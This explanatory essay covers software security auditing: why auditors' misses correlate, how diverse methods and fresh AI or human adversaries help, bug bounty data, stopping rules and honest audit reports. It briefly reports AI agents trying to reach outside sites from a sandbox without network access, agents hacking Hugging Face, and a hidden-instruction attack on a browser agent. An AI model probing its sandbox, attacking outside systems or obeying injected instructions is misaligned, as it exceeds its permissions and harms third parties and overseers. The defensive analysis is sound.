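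The proof carries over to auditors. Let p be the chance that an auditor picked at random from some pool finds a particular flaw, so that 1 − p is the chance of a miss. Two auditors picked separately both miss that flaw with probability (1 − p)². Averaged over all the flaws, the chance that both miss is E[(1 − p)²], where E means the average. If their misses were independent overall, the chance would be (E[1 − p])². The difference between the two is the variance of 1 − p:

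E[(1 − p)²] − (E[1 − p])² = Var(1 − p) ≥ 0

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Otherwise, two auditors from the same pool will jointly miss more flaws than independence predicts. If the first auditor misses a flaw, it is probably one of the harder ones, so the second will probably miss it too.

In the program with 20 easy flaws and ten hard ones, one auditor misses 66% on average. If auditors' misses were independent, two auditors would both miss 44%, or 13.2 flaws, but they actually both miss 14.8. The gap grows with more auditors. All five of a group of five would miss 3.9 flaws if their misses were independent, but they actually miss 10.1, nearly all of them hard.

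Eckhardt and Lee give a more extreme example, using invented but plausible failure rates. A designer who assumed that versions of a program fail independently would order five to bring the chance of a wrong vote below one in a billion, but 17 would be needed.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to teams that use different methods, so that what is hard for one team may be easy for another. If auditor A misses a flaw with probability a and auditor B misses it with probability b, the chance that both miss a typical flaw is

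E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if both auditors tend to miss the same flaws and negative if A tends to find what B misses. When it is negative, the two auditors together miss fewer flaws than independence predicts.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the idea to searching one program for flaws. They showed that if two rounds of method A would leave as many flaws on average as two rounds of method B, one round of each would leave fewer, unless A and B have the same chance of missing each flaw. In the proof, a and b are the chances that one round of A and one round of B miss a given flaw. Because (a − b)² can't be negative, its average can't be either, and multiplying it out gives E[ab] ≤ (E[a²] + E[b²])/2. The result also holds when each flaw is weighted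 by how often it causes failures, and the same algebra works for severity.

When several methods are equally good, the best plan is to spread effort across them as evenly as possible. With five rounds and three methods, running A twice, B once and C twice is better than running A three times and B and C once each.

The condition that the methods are equally good matters, because bringing in a fresh adversary that is bad at finding flaws can leave more of them undiscovered than repeating the old method. If method A has a 10% chance of missing any given flaw and method B has a 90% chance, two rounds of A leave 1% of flaws undiscovered, while one round of each leaves 9%.

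Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted flaws based on real mistakes. Of the students whose results counted, 27 read the code and 36 ran tests. One flaw was missed by 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. From these rates, they calculated the share of flaws that different pairs of methods would miss.

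| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A mixed pair of one reader and one tester did best on both programs, even though testers did worse than readers on average. In program 1, the flaws that were harder for readers also tended slightly to be harder for testers, so a mixed pair can be worth having even when the covariance is positive. The experiment was small, with students working on 16 flaws. For software written in several versions, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) reports clear evidence that diversity helps, but no agreement on how much.

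### What makes an adversary fresh

A fresh adversary is useful if it has a better chance of finding the flaws that the current one misses. Hiring a different firm is not enough to ensure this, but several changes can bring it about.

**The AI model.** Kim and colleagues' seven models found 70 flaws that still crashed a Windows build released nine months later. Only 16 of them were found by more than one model. In 77 of the 110 cases where a model reported one of these flaws, another model had already read the same function and never reported a flaw there.

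Luck explains part of this, because each model searched each component only once. When Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol ten more times with various tools, it found 76 further long-lived flaws that no model had reported in the main comparison. Of those, 58 each turned up in only one run. A team should therefore check that repeated runs of its current model have stopped finding new flaws before concluding it needs a different model.

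Models can also share blind spots. *QuiLL* (2025) tested several older models on published vulnerabilities and found that they largely detected the same ones, while some were missed by every model. In the Windows study, seven models from six companies together missed 170 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed over the next nine months.

GPT-6 Sol found an average of 70 flaws per run with a free disassembler, a tool that turns a compiled program into readable instructions. The average fell to 44 without the names of the program's functions and to 23 without the disassembler. It was 85 and 87 with two commercial disassemblers, but the gain over the free one could be due to chance.

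The *Harness* study found that a map of which functions call which can change the kinds of flaws a model finds, even when the total number of flaws stays the same. Models given the map reported fewer passwords and keys exposed in logs, and more flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf.

GPT-6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5 came entirely from three components that read disk images, where it found 99 flaws and Opus found 39. The two models each found 17 flaws in the other nine components. A company worried about network traffic would learn little from the overall ranking.

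An auditor with the source code can look for mistakes that aren't visible from outside. In the audit of a language model with a hidden objective, the only team that failed couldn't see the training data or the model's internals. An outsider without such access may still try attacks that insiders assume are blocked.

Kim and colleagues gave credit only for crashes, so their agents had no reason to look for a flaw that leaks a password without crashing the program. Many of curl's 2026 vulnerabilities also caused no crash. Changing the same adversary's goal from crashing the program to stealing data may be the easiest change to make.

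How the searchers work together may also matter. Anthropic gave 45 AI agents a shared forum and had them search 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. The agents kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. Anthropic compared them with agents working separately, but it pointed those agents at a limited set of locations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forum.

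### Newcomers in bug bounty programmes

Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws have been bringing in fresh adversaries for years. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. By their fitted curve, a researcher's tenth find in a programme was about one-seventieth as common as a first. Rewards rose for later finds, but too slowly to make up for this. Across all programmes, a researcher's tenth find was about one-eleventh as common as a first, so researchers could expect to earn more by switching programmes.

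The programmes did better than their individual researchers. The number of bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues say this supports Brady and colleagues' theory that each tester exposes a program to a slightly different environment. They advise programmes to spend money on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping researchers who have already done well.

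The data can't fully separate the effects of skill and incentive. Researchers may have left because a newly launched programme offered easier money, not because they had run out of ideas. Maillart and colleagues had no record of the hours each researcher spent. Programmes with more flaws to find may also attract more people. The advice fits the rest of the evidence, but a company shouldn't expect 2.1 times as many finds just from doubling its invitations.

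### What a newcomer costs besides the fee

A newcomer first has to learn the system. In the Windows study, four of the models typically reported a flaw 127,000 to 228,000 tokens after first reading the faulty function, but Kimi took 931,000. If Kim and colleagues had stopped at one million tokens, they would have missed many of Kimi's finds. Human testers also need time to learn. If a three-week engagement includes a week of learning, a second one with the same people buys 50% more searching for the same fee, which can make them a better choice than another newcomer.

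Newcomers also produce false reports, and checking these can cost more than the search. In the *Harness* study, reviewers rejected or could not confirm 5.5% to 34.5% of the reported security flaws, depending on the configuration, while the AI cost between one cent and $2.90 per confirmed flaw. If an engineer paid $100 an hour needs an hour to check each report, checking costs $106 per confirmed flaw at the lowest of these rates and $153 at the highest, a $47 difference that is far larger than any difference in the price of the models.

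Asking a model to review its own reports first removes some of the false ones, but the models in that study also threw out about 10% of the real flaws and bugs they had found. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, recommends using one model to find flaws and a different one to check them, because a single model tends to look at code the same way each time.

Finally, every new adversary is one more party that knows about unpatched flaws. Maillart and colleagues warn that encouraging researchers to move around can push more bugs onto the black market unless companies make reporting quick and predictable. The parties should agree in advance who may see the findings and when anyone may publish them. In its programme for open-source software, Anthropic (2026) tells maintainers privately about validated flaws and gives them time to issue a fix before making the flaws public.

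An AI adversary needs technical limits too. Kim and colleagues ran theirs on machines with no outside network access, and some agents tried to reach other sites, including Microsoft's security advisories.

### Signals for changing adversary and for stopping

A fall in the number of finds is weak evidence by itself that it is time to stop. In the Windows study, GPT-6 Sol found 51 flaws with its first million tokens per component and 22 with its second. A team that stopped once the yield halved would have missed the 43 it found with its third. Grok's finds fell from 18 to 6 and then to 1, so the same rule would have missed only that last one.

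The share of Grok's reports that were both new and valid was a better warning sign. It fell from 18 of 18 in the first period to 6 of 12 in the second and 1 of 12 in the third. Most of the later reports were repeats or failed the checks.

| What the team sees | What to do |
|---|---|
| Most reports are repeats or turn out to be wrong | Change the adversary |
| Outsiders report flaws in code that the adversary has already searched | Change the adversary, and use those flaws to test the new one |
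| The adversary finds planted flaws of one type but not another | Bring in a specialist in the type it misses |
| Finds are rarer, but the adversary is still reaching new code or trying new kinds of attack | Give it more time |
| The current adversary's next find would cost more than a newcomer's | Change the adversary |
| Developers have added a lot of new code | Bring back whoever finds easy flaws most cheaply |

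The conditions for stopping should be stricter, and the team should write them down before the first round. A reasonable set is:

1. The last search covered the version that the company will release, and somebody has attacked every patch in it.
2. At least one fresh adversary has had a clean round, and has also found a good share of planted flaws of the types that matter.
3. The product has passed its held-back tests within the agreed number of attempts.
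4. For every adversary the team could realistically hire, the next find would cost more than it is worth, allowing for severity.

If the money or the time runs out first, the team has stopped for that reason, and its report should say so.

### When redesign or proof is better than another round

If flaws keep coming back round after round, because each patch leads to a new bypass or the same mistake turns up all over the program, the design is probably at fault. Suppose a redesign costs $300,000, removes ten flaws and prevents five more that developers would have added later. That is $20,000 per flaw, the same as the fresh team's first round, and the redesign also removes the flaws that the fresh team would have missed. But the new code may have its own flaws, and a redesign helps only with the kind of flaw it targets. Stenberg estimates, for example, that a memory-safe language would have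 prevented only a minority of curl's 2026 vulnerabilities.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input. Iranmanesh and colleagues contrast their attacking agent, which searches within a budget, with a complete procedure that would settle the question for all inputs. A proof is worth the effort mainly for small, important components with a rule that people can state exactly, especially if one failure would be intolerable or the required failure rate is too low for any test to demonstrate.

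A proof that code enforces a rule is evidence of security only if the rule is the right one. The faulty 2016 patch to plexus-utils made sure that every file's path began with the characters of the target folder's path. Someone could have proved that the patch enforced this rule, and attackers could still have written files to a neighboring folder whose name began with the target folder's name.

Nobody has an exact rule for what counts as a harmful answer from an AI model, so no proof of that kind is available for the model's safeguards. A team can instead limit what a successful attack achieves. If a browser agent can't send an email until the user approves the final text, a hidden instruction can't make it send a resignation letter without the user's approval, however the attack is worded. This protection is imperfect because users may approve without reading, but it doesn't depend on the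 team having found every attack.

### What a report of a clean round must state

A typical overclaim is: "Independent experts tested the product and found no remaining vulnerabilities." Readers will take this to mean that there are none. It also leaves out who searched, for how long and with what chance of success. A sounder version would be:

"In six engineer-weeks with the source code, an outside team found no high-severity flaws in the file-handling code of version 4.2. The team found 12 of 20 planted flaws, so it could easily have missed a real one."

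The rest of the report should let a reader check that sentence. The entries below continue the invented example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Three outside consultants who had not seen the product before, using manual review and one AI model, which the report names |
| Budget | Six engineer-weeks, including one for learning the system, and $10,000 of computing |
| Access and scope | Source code and a test server; file handling only; network code not searched |
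| What counted as a flaw | Anything rated high severity under rules fixed before the round |
| Earlier rounds | Five, all by the in-house team, with 23 flaws patched |
| Detection check | 12 of 20 planted flaws found, so a detection probability of about 36% to 81% for flaws like these |
| Held-back tests | 300 attacks, used once, none successful; at most about 1% of similar attacks should work |
| Patches since | Two, both replayed against old attacks but not yet attacked afresh |
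| Estimate of the remainder | The chance that one high-severity flaw remains, as opposed to none, fell from 50% to 29% |
| Expiry | After 90 days, at the next change to the file-handling code, or when somebody reports a serious flaw that this round should have found |

The 29% follows from Bayes' rule. If one flaw remained, a team with a 60% chance of detecting it would miss it 40% of the time. With a 50% prior probability that the flaw was there, the probability after a round that finds nothing is 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or about 0.29. The 50% was the team's own opinion before the round, and the report has to state it so that readers can substitute theirs.

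Published reports already include some of these items. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. The report opens with the dates it covers and a statement about what OpenAI removed, then gives the total time the three investigators spent at OpenAI's offices, which was six days. Any evaluation that depends on a company's cooperation should include a similar statement about redactions. Anthropic's public dashboard of open-source vulnerabilities dates its figures and counts untested candidates separately from findings that outside firms have checked.

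Kim and colleagues also report what their adversaries missed, which is rarer and more useful. A reader who knows that seven models found 58 of 228 flaws that were later fixed will not overestimate what a clean round by any one of them shows. Most teams can't give such a figure at release because it depends on what others find later. They can add it when the report expires by listing every serious flaw found since then in the version they tested.

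The expiry date matters even if nobody changes the product, because attackers get better tools. The 90 days in the example are a judgment, and a team should choose a shorter period when new AI models arrive every few weeks. In August, for instance, the lull in curl's vulnerability reports ended within four days.
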